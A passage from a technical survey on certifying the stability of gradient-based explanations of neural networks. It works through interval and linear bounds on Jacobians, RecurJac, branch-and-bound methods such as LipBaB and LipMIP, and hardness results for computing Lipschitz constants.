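For inputs between $-1$ and $1$, the upper lines are $h_1 \le (x+1)/2$ and $h_2 \le (1-x)/2$. The $x$ cancels when they are added, so $h_1 + h_2 \le 1$, and the lower lines give $h_1 + h_2 \ge 0$ in the same way. The pre-activation $2h_1+2h_2-1$ then lies in $[-1,1]$, which is its true range, while intervals gave $[-1,3]$. In the variant with 1.5 in place of 3, the other pre-activation lies in $[0.5, 1.5]$, so the neuron is always on, although intervals had classified it as unstable.

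The derivatives come next. In a network with one hidden layer, let $w_r$ be the output weight of neuron $r$, $s_r$ its slope, and $V_{rj}$ the weight that connects it to feature $j$. The derivative of the score with respect to that feature is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j} = \sum_r w_r\, s_r\, V_{rj}.$$

Only the slopes vary, and each multiplies a fixed number $w_r V_{rj}$. The derivative is largest when each slope is at its upper limit if that number is positive and at its lower limit if it is negative. The opposite choices give the lower bound. For ReLU, both bounds start with the sum of the products for the neurons that are always on. Adding the positive products of the unstable neurons gives the upper bound, and adding their negative products instead gives the lower bound.

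The two-neuron network from the first section has the gradient $(1+3s,\, 2-3s)$. The unstable neuron's product is $3$ for the first feature and $-3$ for the second, so $s=1$ gives the upper limit of the first entry and the lower limit of the second. The rule returns the box $[1,4]\times[-1,2]$, which is exact.

The number of slope patterns grows exponentially with the number of unstable neurons, but this calculation takes only one pass because each gradient entry can be bounded using its own worst-case pattern. Bounding the entries jointly is much harder because the same pattern must apply to all of them. Zhang and colleagues cite a proof by Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang that finding the largest possible sum of absolute gradient entries is NP-complete even with one hidden layer.

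For deeper networks, Fast-Lip applies the sign rule one layer at a time and keeps a lower and an upper bound on every derivative. This is the same arithmetic as the interval backward pass with the four-corner rule, so any advantage over plain IBP comes from the tighter pre-activation ranges. Weng and colleagues used the resulting gradient box only to bound the gradient's norm. Four years later, Wicker and colleagues turned such a box into a certificate for explanations. Fast-Lip also has the same weakness as IBP. On the hand-worked network, it still subtracts $[-1,1]$ from $[-1,1]$ and gets $[-2,2]$. Zhang and colleagues report that Fast-Lip quickly becomes less effective with depth and is useful for certifying predictions only in networks of fewer than four layers.

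### RecurJac

Zhang and colleagues' RecurJac algorithm applies the sign rule across several layers at once. Take a neuron $r$ in hidden layer $k$. Let $g_r$ be the derivative of the score with respect to the neuron's output, $s_r$ its slope, and $W^{(k)}_{rj}$ the weight from neuron $j$ in the layer below. Neuron $r$ contributes $g_r\, s_r\, W^{(k)}_{rj}$ to the derivative for neuron $j$. Earlier steps give the bounds $L_r \le g_r \le U_r$.

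Suppose first that $g_r$ cannot change sign, because $L_r \ge 0$ or $U_r \le 0$. The sign of $g_r W^{(k)}_{rj}$ then determines which slope is the worst case, exactly as in a network with one hidden layer. RecurJac sets the slope to that value, $\hat s_{rj}$, and the contribution becomes a fixed multiple of $g_r$. But $g_r$ is itself a sum over the neurons of the next layer, so the algorithm substitutes that sum and merges two weight matrices into one:

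$$\widehat W_{ij} = \sum_{r} W^{(k+1)}_{ir}\; \hat s_{rj}\; W^{(k)}_{rj},$$

where the sum runs over the neurons whose $g_r$ has a fixed sign. The result has the form of a derivative in a network with one layer fewer, and the algorithm calls itself on that shallower network. The lower limit needs a second merged matrix with the opposite slopes.

If $g_r$ can take either sign, RecurJac uses a constant bound. For the upper bound, it multiplies the largest slope by $U_r W^{(k)}_{rj}$ when the weight is positive and by $L_r W^{(k)}_{rj}$ when the weight is negative. This is valid, but it ignores how the contribution depends on $g_r$.

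A small network shows the difference. Let $h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x+2)$ and $h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(2-x)$ for $x$ between $-1$ and $1$, and let

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2) + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(2h_1 + h_2 - 6).$$

Both first-layer neurons are always on, and so is the first neuron of the second layer. The other second-layer neuron has pre-activation $x$, so its slope $s$ can be 0 or 1. The derivatives of the score with respect to $h_1$ and $h_2$ are $1+4s$ and $1+2s$, and the derivative with respect to $x$ is their difference, $2s$. Fast-Lip subtracts $[1,3]$ from $[1,5]$ and gets $[-2,4]$. Because both derivatives are positive, RecurJac merges the two weight matrices. The merged weights from $x$ to the second-layer neurons are $1-1=0$ and $2-1=1$, and applying the sign rule to what remains gives $[0,2]$. This bound is exact and proves that increasing $x$ never lowers the score.

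The improvement disappears if the first output weight changes from $1$ to $-1$. The two derivatives become $4s-1$ and $2s-1$, which can each take either sign, while their difference is still $2s$. RecurJac now bounds both derivatives by constants and returns $[-2,4]$. The slopes it multiplies by are exactly 1 at every input in the region, so this step needed no approximation. Shi and colleagues point out this loss of precision, which arises because RecurJac uses an interval whenever the sign of the incoming derivative is undetermined, even for a neuron with a fixed slope.

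For a network with $H$ layers, the recursion takes at most $H$ times as much computation as Fast-Lip. Zhang and colleagues also ran it forward, from the input towards the output. This usually gave slightly tighter bounds, because pre-activation ranges widen with depth and the forward order starts where they are narrowest. However, the forward order needs one run per input feature, which means thousands of runs for an image. The backward order needs one run per output, so explaining a single class takes only one run.

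The sign rule requires slopes that are never negative. Zhang and colleagues assume a continuous activation function that is differentiable almost everywhere, with a slope between 0 and some constant $C$. ReLU, leaky ReLU (which has a small positive slope $\alpha$ for negative inputs), sigmoid, tanh and arctan all qualify. GELU, which is common in language models, does not, because its slope is negative for some inputs. For sigmoid, tanh and arctan, the slope is largest at the point of the pre-activation range nearest to zero and smallest at the point farthest from zero. For the sigmoid on the earlier range from $-1$ to $2$, the slope therefore lies in $[0.105, 0.25]$.

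Zhang and colleagues used these bounds to rule out *stationary points*, inputs where the whole gradient is zero, by showing that at least one gradient entry keeps its sign. They trained networks of 2 to 10 layers on handwritten digits, with leaky ReLU and $\alpha = 0.3$. For each of 500 images of the digit 1, they computed the largest radius within which at least one entry provably kept its sign. For the two-layer network the radius was infinite, so at least one pixel affects the score in the same direction at every input.

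This result depends on leaky ReLU. If the positive products for a feature add up to $P$ and the negative ones to $-N$, the derivative with respect to that feature is at least $0.3P - N$ for every input, which is positive when $0.3P > N$. With ordinary ReLU, the lower bound is $-N$, which is never positive.

The radius shrank steadily as the networks got deeper. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that optimal adversarial examples are harder to find in deep networks. But the bounds also get looser with depth, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

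### The backward pass as part of the graph

A *computation graph* lists the operations that lead from a network's input to its output. Shi and colleagues append the backward pass to this graph. The added part starts from the last weight matrix, multiplies it by the slopes of the last hidden layer, then by the weights of that layer, and so on down to the input. Each slope depends on a pre-activation from the original part. A program can build the extension by traversing the original graph, as automatic differentiation does in training. Linear bounds can then pass through the whole graph if every nonlinear operation has two enclosing lines.

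Shi and colleagues end the computational graph with the norm of the Jacobian because they want a Lipschitz constant. A gradient box needs only bounds on the Jacobian's entries, one operation before the norm, and the method computes these bounds anyway.

The forward part supplies the pre-activation ranges. Multiplying by the fixed slope of a stable neuron is linear, so it needs no relaxation. Keeping this step linear is enough to fix the example on which RecurJac failed. The terms $4s-1$ and $2s-1$ stay linear, so their constants cancel and the result is $[0,2]$.

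An unstable neuron multiplies the derivative $J$ that arrives from the later layers by a slope $s$ between 0 and 1. For any given $J$, the product satisfies

$$\min(J, 0) \;\le\; J s \;\le\; \max(J, 0),$$

and it can reach both limits. The upper limit is simply ReLU applied to $J$, and the lower limit is ReLU flipped horizontally and vertically. If $J$ lies in $[L,U]$, the enclosing lines are:

| Range of $J$ | Lower line | Upper line |
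|---|---|---|
| $L \ge 0$ | $0$ | $J$ |
| $U \le 0$ | $J$ | $0$ |
| $L < 0 < U$ | $\dfrac{-L}{U-L}\,(J-U)$ | $\dfrac{U}{U-L}\,(J-L)$ |

In the last row, the upper line runs from $0$ at $J=L$ to $U$ at $J=U$, and the lower line from $L$ to $0$. (The appendix of Shi and colleagues prints $J+L$ for $J-L$ in an intermediate step, but their final formulas are correct.)

To bound an entry of the input gradient, the method starts from the first-layer weights and works towards the output. At each unstable neuron, it uses the upper or lower line according to the sign of the neuron's coefficient. It then writes each $J$ in terms of the derivatives one layer later, adds up each neuron's coefficients, and repeats. The process ends at the last weight matrix, whose entries are constants, so the resulting bound is a number. The lines for each layer depend on the limits $L$ and $U$, so the method must first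 compute these limits by running the same procedure from every later hidden layer.

### The optimality theorem and its scope

Shi and colleagues prove that these lines are the best possible for a single neuron. Any other valid upper line lies strictly above theirs at every point between $L$ and $U$, and any other valid lower line lies strictly below. In the mixed-sign case, a valid upper line must be at least $0$ at $J=L$ and at least $U$ at $J=U$. Their upper line has exactly those values, so any other valid upper line is at least as high at both ends and therefore everywhere in between.

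The linear bounds on the product $Js$ have an optimum and need no tuning, unlike the lower bound on an unstable ReLU in the forward pass. Any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound on that ReLU, and the best slope depends on the rest of the network. Some verifiers therefore tune the slope by gradient descent.

The theorem takes $L$, $U$ and the slope range $[0,1]$ as given and lets $J$ and $s$ vary independently. In a real network, $J$ and $s$ depend on the same input, and $L$ and $U$ may already be too wide, so the final gradient box can be loose even though every line used to compute it is optimal. For example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ equals $x$ and has derivative 1, but the method returns $[0,2]$ around zero. The derivative calculation uses the input region only to find the range of each slope, so it cannot account for one neuron being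 on exactly when the other is off.

### RecurJac as the zero-slope case

RecurJac also fits into this scheme. When $J$ can take either sign, RecurJac bounds the product $Js$ by the constants $L$ and $U$, which are lines with slope zero. Shi and colleagues show that, given the same slope ranges, their method reproduces RecurJac exactly if it uses these constants for every neuron whose incoming derivative can take either sign. On a plot of $Js$ against $J$, the constants enclose a rectangle of area $(U-L)^2$, and the sloped lines always enclose half that area.

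The sloped lines still depend on $J$, which matters more than the area. On the hand-worked network over $[-1,1]$, the derivative of the score is $s_1 J_1 - s_2 J_2$, where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the first-layer slopes. $J_1$ and $J_2$ both equal $2s-1$, where $s$ is the slope of the unstable second-layer neuron, so both lie in $[-1,1]$. RecurJac replaces each product with $[-1,1]$ and obtains $[-2,2]$, the same result as plain intervals.

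With $L=-1$ and $U=1$, the sloped lines are $(J-1)/2$ and $(J+1)/2$. The upper limit uses the upper line for the first product and the lower line for the second, which enters with a minus sign:

$$s_1J_1 - s_2J_2 \;\le\; \frac{J_1+1}{2} - \frac{J_2-1}{2} \;=\; 1 + \frac{J_1 - J_2}{2}.$$

Next, we substitute expressions for $J_1$ and $J_2$ in terms of the second-layer neurons. Both have the same weights, 2 and $-1$, so every coefficient cancels and the upper limit is 1. The same steps give a lower limit of $-1$. The true derivative takes both values, so the box $[-1,1]$ is exact, and its width falls from 4 to 2. With a tolerance of 3, we can now certify stability, which we could not do with intervals. The shared $J$ was enough to get this result without using the relation between $s_1$ and $s_2$.

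For the same slope ranges, the sloped lines never produce a wider gradient box than RecurJac. Each line stays within the constants over the whole range of $J$, and bounding a sum directly is never worse than adding separate bounds on its terms. But Shi and colleagues report one network of depth 2 on which RecurJac's Lipschitz bound was tighter, at 15.45 against 16.00 for the sloped lines, with an exact value of 15.42. The most likely explanation is that the two programs used different pre-activation ranges.

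Shi and colleagues also tested whether the tighter bounds can establish the direction of a feature's influence. They trained a network to predict from census data whether a person has a high income. For each of 100 test examples, they bounded the derivative for one feature over its full range in the dataset, with the others held fixed. A positive lower limit proves that the score for high income rises with the feature over that range. The sloped lines gave a positive lower limit for age in 40% of the examples, compared with 32% for RecurJac, and for weekly working hours in 98%, compared with 95%.

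For capital gains the figures were only 5% and 0%, and Shi and colleagues conclude from this that the network had learned little monotonicity in that feature. The experiment cannot support this conclusion, because the bound is likely to be loose when a feature varies over its full range.

### Smooth activations and pooling

For activation functions other than ReLU, the slope lies in an interval $[a,b]$ that depends on the pre-activation range. Shi and colleagues replace the limits $\min(J,0)$ and $\max(J,0)$ with $\min(aJ, bJ)$ and $\max(aJ, bJ)$. If $J$ can take either sign, the upper line passes through $aL$ at $J=L$ and $bU$ at $J=U$, and the lower line passes through $bL$ and $aU$ at the same points. The relaxation does not require $a$ to be positive, so it also covers GELU and other functions that RecurJac's sign rule excludes.

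For sigmoid slopes in $[0.105, 0.25]$ and $J$ in $[-1,1]$, the linear bounds are $0.1775J \pm 0.0725$, which are 0.145 apart. RecurJac's constant bounds are $\pm 0.25$, which are 0.5 apart. The gap between the linear bounds shrinks to zero as the range of sigmoid slopes narrows to a single value, but the gap between the constant bounds remains as long as $J$ is uncertain.

The slope of a smooth activation also varies gradually with the pre-activation, so it can have linear bounds too. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) uses such bounds for networks that certify the safety of a controlled system. Such a network, called a neural control barrier function, assigns a number to each state of the system, and the safety proof requires a condition on how fast that number changes as the system moves. This rate depends on the network's gradient,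 so the proof needs bounds on the gradient over a whole region of states. The method bounds the derivative of each activation above and below by linear functions of its pre-activation, multiplies these bounds by the weights, and substitutes the linear bounds on the pre-activation from earlier layers.

The benefit is easy to see if softplus (with $\beta = 1$) replaces ReLU in the function that equals $x$. The difference $\mathrm{softplus}(x) - \mathrm{softplus}(-x)$ also equals $x$, and its derivative is $\sigma(x) + \sigma(-x) = 1$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. For $x$ between $-1$ and $1$, each slope lies between about 0.269 and 0.731. If the slopes vary independently, the derivative can be anything from 0.538 to 1.462. But over this range the sigmoid also satisfies

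$$0.492 + 0.231z \;\le\; \sigma(z) \;\le\; 0.508 + 0.231z .$$

Adding the bounds for $z=x$ and $z=-x$ cancels the $x$ and leaves $[0.984, 1.016]$, which is almost 30 times narrower. Linear bounds on the slopes can thus recover relations between neurons that are lost when each slope has a separate interval. In deeper networks, the chain rule multiplies several varying slopes. The product of two linear functions is quadratic, so each multiplication needs a further relaxation, which widens the bounds again.

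Max pooling needs no new relaxation. Zhang and colleagues rewrite the larger of two values as

$$\max(h_1, h_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 - h_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(h_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-h_2)$$

and apply this repeatedly for larger groups, which adds a number of layers proportional to the logarithm of the group's size. If the pooled values can be negative, the rewriting costs some tightness. The derivative with respect to $h_2$ is then a combination of three slopes whose bounds run from $-1$ to $2$, although the true derivative is always 0 or 1. In many networks the pooling layer comes directly after a ReLU layer, so $h_2$ is never negative. The last two terms then reduce to $h_2$, and the bounds on the derivative are $[0,1]$.

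### Software for derivative bounds

auto_LiRPA, an open-source library for linear bounds, includes the method of Shi and colleagues. A user writes the computation as an ordinary forward pass, and the library walks through the graph and derives bounds for any node in it. Verified Intelligence, the project that publishes the library, dates its support for Jacobians, Jacobian-vector products and local Lipschitz constants to November 2022.

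A *Jacobian-vector product* is the rate at which the outputs change when the input moves in a chosen direction. Bounding it directly can give a tighter range than the gradient box does. In the two-neuron network, the gradient entries always sum to 3, so moving both features together by the same amount changes the score at a rate of exactly 3. Adding the limits of the box $[1,4]\times[-1,2]$ gives the looser range $[0,6]$. A linear bound on the product combines the coefficients of $s$ before taking the worst case, so they cancel and the bound is exact.

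The same library is the core of α,β-CROWN, a verifier for neural networks. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on its use in control, describes backward linear propagation for general computation graphs. The method can handle any nonlinear operation if a program can efficiently compute two lines that enclose it. To bound derivatives, a new type of layer therefore needs one relaxation for its output and another for its derivative.

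According to the tutorial, one propagation takes about as long as an ordinary gradient computation. A full gradient box requires many propagations, since every layer needs its own intermediate bounds in both the forward and the backward part. Each propagation is still fast enough that a verifier can divide the input region into many smaller ones and bound them in parallel, which tightens the overall bounds.

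## Branch-and-bound and exact solvers

Linear bounds lose precision at unstable neurons because they must allow every slope between 0 and 1. *Branch-and-bound* removes this uncertainty by dividing the problem into cases. If one case contains the inputs that switch a neuron on and another those that switch it off, the neuron's slope is fixed in each. The method bounds every case separately, and the worst of these bounds holds for the whole region.

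A single split can make a large difference. The hand-worked network from the earlier sections has $h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, $h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ and

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(2h_1 + 2h_2 - 1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(3 - h_1 - h_2).$$

For inputs between $-1$ and $1$, plain intervals bounded the network's derivative by $[-2,2]$, although the true range is $[-1,1]$. Splitting the region at $x=0$ gives a tighter bound. In the positive half, $h_1$ is on and $h_2$ is off, so the derivative with respect to $x$ equals the derivative with respect to $h_1$. As before, this is $2s-1$, where $s$ is the slope of the unstable second-layer neuron, so it lies in $[-1,1]$. In the negative half, only $h_2$ contributes, and multiplying by its weight of $-1$ leaves the interval $[-1,1]$ unchanged. The bound over both halves is therefore $[-1,1]$, which is exact.

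Each half contains only one copy of $2s-1$, so the subtraction that widened the interval bound on the full region no longer occurs.

### The loop of Shi and colleagues

Shi and colleagues put their linear bounds inside a branch-and-bound loop to tighten the norm of the Jacobian. The loop keeps a pool of cases, each of which lists a pre-activation range for every neuron. At the start, the pool holds one case with the ranges for the whole region. Each round has three steps:

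1. Take the cases with the loosest bounds from the pool. The program handles several at once.
2. In each of them, choose an unstable neuron with range $(l,u)$ and make two new cases, one with the range $(l,-\tilde\epsilon)$ and one with $(\tilde\epsilon,u)$, where $\tilde\epsilon$ is a tiny number such as $10^{-9}$. (The paper prints $l$ instead of $u$ in the second range.)
3. Compute the bounds for the new cases and return them to the pool.

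The loop ends when it reaches a time limit or has no case left to split. It then returns the loosest bound in the pool.

This answer is sound whenever the loop stops, because the cases in the pool always cover every slope pattern that the region allows, and each case has a valid bound. Stopping early can only make the answer looser. For ReLU networks, the small gap between $-\tilde\epsilon$ and $\tilde\epsilon$ does not affect soundness, because the bound for a case depends only on the slopes and therefore also holds for any input inside the gap that produces the same slopes.

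The order of the splits determines how quickly the bound improves. Suppose that the derivative $J$ arriving at a neuron lies in $[L,U]$. Shi and colleagues give the neuron the score

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(U-L)^2 \times \text{(the coefficient of this neuron in the current bound)}$$

and split the neuron with the highest score. If $J$ can take either sign, the first factor is the area between the two lines that enclose the product of $J$ and the slope. Splitting fixes the slope and removes this area, so the score estimates the improvement without computing any new bounds.

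As written, the formula gives a score of zero to every neuron in the last hidden layer, because $J$ is a fixed output weight there and $U=L$. In the two-neuron network from the first section, however, the unstable neuron has $J=3$, and splitting it determines the whole gradient. An implementation needs another measure for neurons in this layer, such as the size of $J$.

### Cases that no input can reach

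When Shi and colleagues split a neuron, they leave the ranges of all other neurons unchanged. De Palma and colleagues also keep the intermediate ranges fixed after a split when they verify predictions. This saves time but discards information. In the hand-worked network, $h_1$ is on only if $x$ is positive, and then $h_2$ must be off. A method that only sets the slope of $h_1$ to 1 still treats the slope of $h_2$ as unknown, and plain intervals return $[-2,2]$ as before. Splitting $h_2$ as well doesn't help, because one of the four resulting cases has both neurons on, and intervals still give that case the bound $[-2,2]$ even though no input can produce it. The split at $x=0$ worked because it restricted the input.

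Impossible cases can loosen linear bounds too. The function $2x - \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ equals $x$, so its derivative is 1, but a case with both neurons off gives a derivative of 2, and further splitting cannot remove that case. This probably also happened in one experiment by Shi and colleagues, where the branch-and-bound loop finished well before its time limit with a Lipschitz bound of 15.82, above the exact value of 15.71.

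*LipBaB* avoids the problem by making each case a region of input space. To split a neuron, it adds the inequality $z>0$ to one case and $z<0$ to the other, where $z$ is the neuron's pre-activation. A linear programming solver checks whether any input satisfies all of a case's inequalities, and *LipBaB* discards the case if none does. This check requires $z$ to be a linear function of the input, which is guaranteed only if every neuron in the earlier layers has a fixed slope. *LipBaB* therefore always splits an undecided neuron from the earliest layer that has one.

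After each split, the method checks whether the new inequalities also settle the signs of other neurons. It checks the neurons one by one, fixing those whose signs are settled, until it finds one that can still take either sign, and splits that one next. Every split therefore produces two cases that contain inputs. If the region has $p$ linear pieces, the search creates at most $2p-1$ cases. The hand-worked network has four pieces on $[-1,1]$, with boundaries at $-0.5$, $0$ and $0.5$, so the limit is seven cases: the full region, its two halves and the four pieces.

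*LipBaB* bounds the Jacobian of each case with interval matrix products, which are looser than the linear bounds of Shi and colleagues but exact once every slope is fixed. A case with every slope fixed also gives a lower bound on the largest norm, since some input has that Jacobian. The search can stop when the upper and lower bounds meet or are within a chosen factor of each other. *LipBaB* works for any $p$-norm.

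The linear programming solver has a finite tolerance, so it may occasionally accept an empty region as feasible. *LipBaB* may then report a value above the true maximum, which is still a valid upper bound.

*ExLipBaB* (Splittgerber, 2026) extends the method to any network built from continuous piecewise linear functions, including leaky ReLU, max pooling and GroupSort, which sorts small groups of values. A case then records which linear piece of each function applies. For max pooling, it records which pooled value is largest. Splittgerber also computes the Jacobian at a few random inputs before the search begins. The largest Jacobian norm found is a better initial lower bound than zero, which lets the search discard more cases early.

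### Slopes as binary variables

A *mixed-integer program* maximises or minimises a linear function under linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. LipMIP, the method of Jordan and Dimakis, encodes a network's forward and backward passes as such a program and solves it with a standard solver. Each unstable neuron has a binary variable $s$ for its slope.

The first pair of constraints connects $s$ to the pre-activation $z$, which lies between $l<0$ and $u>0$:

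$$(1-s)\,l \;\le\; z \;\le\; s\,u .$$

If $s=1$, the constraints require $0 \le z \le u$, and if $s=0$, they require $l \le z \le 0$. The backward pass also needs the product $y = Js$, which is not linear because both factors vary. With $L \le 0 \le U$ as limits on $J$, four linear constraints describe it exactly:

$$L s \le y \le U s, \qquad J - U(1-s) \le y \le J - L(1-s).$$

When $s=0$, the first two constraints force $y$ to be zero, and when $s=1$, the last two force $y$ to equal $J$. The forward pass uses the same constraints to multiply $z$ by $s$, which gives the ReLU output. The limits $l$, $u$, $L$ and $U$ come from a preliminary run of Fast-Lip.

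The appendix of Jordan and Dimakis gives different constraints on $z$, $z \ge (s-1)u$ and $z \le s(1-l)-1$, which are wrong. In the two-neuron network, the unstable neuron has $l=-0.3$ and $u=0.5$, so $s=0$ would require $-0.5 \le z \le -1$, which is impossible. The program would therefore exclude every input that switches the neuron off, leaving $(4,-1)$ as the only possible gradient. The proof in the appendix shows that the constraints exclude the wrong slope, but not that they allow the right one. The software is probably correct, since Shi and colleagues obtained the same value, 12.13, from LipMIP and *LipBaB* on their smallest network.

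A solver typically starts by letting $s$ be any number between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into a linear program that is much faster to solve. This relaxation is closely related to linear bounds. For a given $J$, the largest $y$ that the four product constraints allow occurs where $Us = J - L(1-s)$. Solving for $s$ gives

$$s = \frac{J-L}{U-L}, \qquad y = \frac{U}{U-L}\,(J-L),$$

which is exactly the upper line of Shi and colleagues for a $J$ that can take either sign. The linear program also keeps the constraints that connect the slopes to the pre-activations, so it can exclude some combinations that the lines allow. The solver then splits on the binary variables, so LipMIP is also a form of branch-and-bound. Jordan and Dimakis note that most solvers can stop early and still return a valid upper bound.

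LipMIP is exact for networks in general position. At a ReLU's kink, its constraints allow a slope of either 0 or 1, so for $2x - \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ it can set both slopes to 0 at $x=0$ and return a derivative of 2. *LipBaB* uses strict inequalities, which exclude the kink, and finds the correct value of 1. LipMIP also needs a norm that linear constraints can express, such as the sum or the maximum of the absolute entries. *MIQCQP reformulation of the ReLU neural networks Lipschitz constant estimation problem* (2024) replaces the constraints on the activations with quadratic ones. It derives lower and upper bounds on the Lipschitz constant and gives conditions under which both equal the exact value.

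### How hard the exact problem is

All of these exact methods can take exponential time. A problem is *NP-hard* if a fast algorithm for it would also give fast algorithms for a large class of difficult problems, and most researchers believe no such algorithm exists. Finding the largest gradient norm is NP-hard even with one hidden layer, and a small construction based on *Max-Cut* shows why. Max-Cut asks how to divide the vertices of a graph into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between the groups.

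Build a network with one neuron per vertex and one input feature per edge. Each feature enters the neuron at one end of its edge with weight 1 and the neuron at the other end with weight $-1$, and all output weights are 1. For a triangle, this gives

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_3) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_2 - x_3),$$

with the gradient $(s_1 - s_2,\; s_2 - s_3,\; s_1 - s_3)$. An entry is $1$ or $-1$ if the edge joins an active neuron to an inactive one, and zero otherwise. The sum of absolute entries is therefore the number of edges between the two groups, and its maximum is the solution to Max-Cut. For the triangle the maximum is 2, because three vertices in two groups always leave two of them together.

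The sign rule immediately gives the range $[-1,1]$ for each of the three entries, and this range is exact in any region around the origin. Adding up the largest absolute values gives 3, but the true maximum of the sum is 2, because no slope pattern makes all three entries nonzero at once.

Virmaux and Scaman (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, proved that computing a network's Lipschitz constant is NP-hard for one hidden layer and the Euclidean norm. They start from the NP-hard problem of maximising a convex quadratic function over a hypercube, and build a network whose slopes are the variables and whose squared gradient norm is the quadratic function. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) extends the result to every $p$-norm. It also shows that, under the *exponential time hypothesis* (the assumption that 3SAT, a standard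 logic problem, takes exponential time), the exponent of the running time must grow at least in proportion to the number of input features. Networks with one hidden layer and few input features are manageable because a search can list all their linear pieces.

With more layers, finding the largest value of a single gradient entry also becomes hard. Jordan and Dimakis start from the problem of finding the largest *independent set* (a set of vertices with no edges between them) in a graph. Their network has one input per vertex and two hidden layers. A neuron in the second hidden layer is active only if the input for its vertex is close to 1 and the inputs for all neighbouring vertices are close to $-1$, so the vertices of the active neurons always form an independent set. In one version of the proof, they add an extra input whose derivative grows by the same amount for every active neuron.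 The largest value of this derivative then determines the size of the largest independent set.

The size of a graph's largest independent set is also hard to approximate. Jordan and Dimakis prove that, under the exponential time hypothesis, no polynomial-time algorithm is guaranteed to approximate the Lipschitz constant to within a factor that grows almost linearly with the size of the network's description. Their result covers perturbations measured by the sum or the maximum of the absolute changes. Any fast and sound method, including linear bounds, is therefore extremely loose on some networks.

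*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* goes further and shows that with two hidden layers, approximation within any factor is NP-hard. The proof builds a network that ends in a single ReLU neuron and shows that deciding whether the network is constant is hard. Because of the final ReLU, the network's output is never negative, so it cannot be a non-constant linear function over the whole input space. If the network isn't constant, its gradient must therefore change somewhere. This means that deciding whether every gradient width over the whole space is zero is also NP-hard.

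Depth alone makes the Lipschitz constant hard to approximate. *APX-Hardness of Computing Lipschitz Constants for Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programs* (2026) considers networks with one input and one output. A tent function rises and then falls, and composing $n$ of them folds the interval from 0 to 1 into $2^n$ pieces, one for each true/false assignment to $n$ variables. The paper uses this to show that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an approximation ratio below 22/21 unless P = NP. With one input, the Lipschitz constant is the largest absolute derivative, so the result also applies to a single gradient entry.

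Jordan and Dimakis show that deciding whether the gradient norm reaches some value $k$ is NP-complete, and a single input can prove that it does. Deciding whether a given number is a valid Lipschitz constant is coNP-complete. A single input can refute an invalid constant, but for some networks a valid one probably has no short proof. Finding an unstable explanation is like the first problem, and proving that an explanation is stable is like the second.

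These are all worst-case results, and a trained network can be much easier to analyze on a small region. A region with only ten unstable neurons has at most 1,024 slope patterns to examine.

### From one norm to one width per feature

A search for the largest Jacobian norm skips cases that cannot contain the maximum, but those cases may be important for an explanation. Suppose a network with one input has two cases. The derivative is exactly 10 in the first case. In the second, it lies between 5 and 6, but the computed bounds are $[-9,9]$. The search correctly stops at 10 without splitting the second case. The resulting bound on the width of the derivative's range is $10-(-9)=19$, although the true width is 5.

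The program also has to combine cases differently for a width than for the norm. For the norm, it takes the largest value from any single case. For a width, it has to take the largest upper limit and the smallest lower limit across all cases before subtracting. In the hand-worked network, the derivative is constant on each of the four linear pieces, so each piece has a width of zero. But the derivative is $1$ on some pieces and $-1$ on others, so the width over the whole region is 2. A program that returned the largest width of any piece would wrongly certify the explanation as perfectly stable.

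The most direct approach is to maximise and minimise each gradient entry separately. In LipMIP, the objective becomes the entry, which is simpler than a norm. In Shi and colleagues' loop, the bound starts from the entry, and the coefficients in the neuron scores change accordingly. This takes two searches per feature, or 1,568 for a 28-by-28-pixel image. Alternatively, all features can share one pool of cases, because bounding a case already bounds every gradient entry. The program would then find the feature that exceeds its tolerance by the most and split the case that sets that feature's limit.

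Computing a single number that summarises the change in the explanation takes only one search. For example, the gradient at the centre of the region is a fixed vector, so subtracting it before taking the norm keeps the program linear. LipMIP would then find the largest total change from the centre, which is 6 in the two-neuron network.

A certificate also doesn't need the exact width, so the search can stop as soon as the upper bound on every width is within its tolerance. It can also stop as soon as two known gradients differ by more than the tolerance, which proves the explanation unstable. Splittgerber's random evaluations would help find such gradients. In the hand-worked network, the derivative is $-1$ at $0.25$ and $1$ at $0.75$, so two evaluations rule out any tolerance below 2. Certifying a tolerance of 3 requires only the split at $x=0$, even with plain intervals.

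Splitting the input range of a smooth activation function can narrow its slope interval but never reduces it to a single value. For the sigmoid on the earlier range from $-1$ to $2$, splitting at $0.5$ replaces the slope interval $[0.105, 0.25]$ with $[0.197, 0.25]$ on the left and $[0.105, 0.235]$ on the right. Branch-and-bound can keep tightening the bounds for such networks, but it usually cannot finish with an exact answer as it can for ReLU.

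If the computation graph includes the backward pass, α,β-CROWN and other verifiers that accept general graphs can check a limit on a gradient entry as they would a limit on any other output. Certifying an explanation should therefore not require a new kind of solver. Jordan and Dimakis, *LipBaB*, and Shi and colleagues measure Lipschitz constants in their experiments, and Shi and colleagues also measure monotonicity. These experiments do not test the stability of explanations, so they do not show how many of the explanations that interval bounds fail to certify could be certified after splitting.

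## From gradient bounds to a verdict on the explanation

A gradient box bounds every entry of the input gradient. To determine whether the explanation can change in a way that matters, Wicker and colleagues choose a measure of how much two explanations differ, set a threshold $\tau$, and look for the worst explanation in the box. If that explanation is on the safe side of the threshold, no attack can succeed; otherwise, the result is inconclusive.

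### The worst explanation under mean squared error

Let $v$ be the gradient at the original input, and let $[\underline{v}_i, \overline{v}_i]$ be the range of its $i$-th entry over the region. Wicker and colleagues measure the difference between $v$ and another explanation $v'$ by the mean squared error,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (v'_i - v_i)^2,$$

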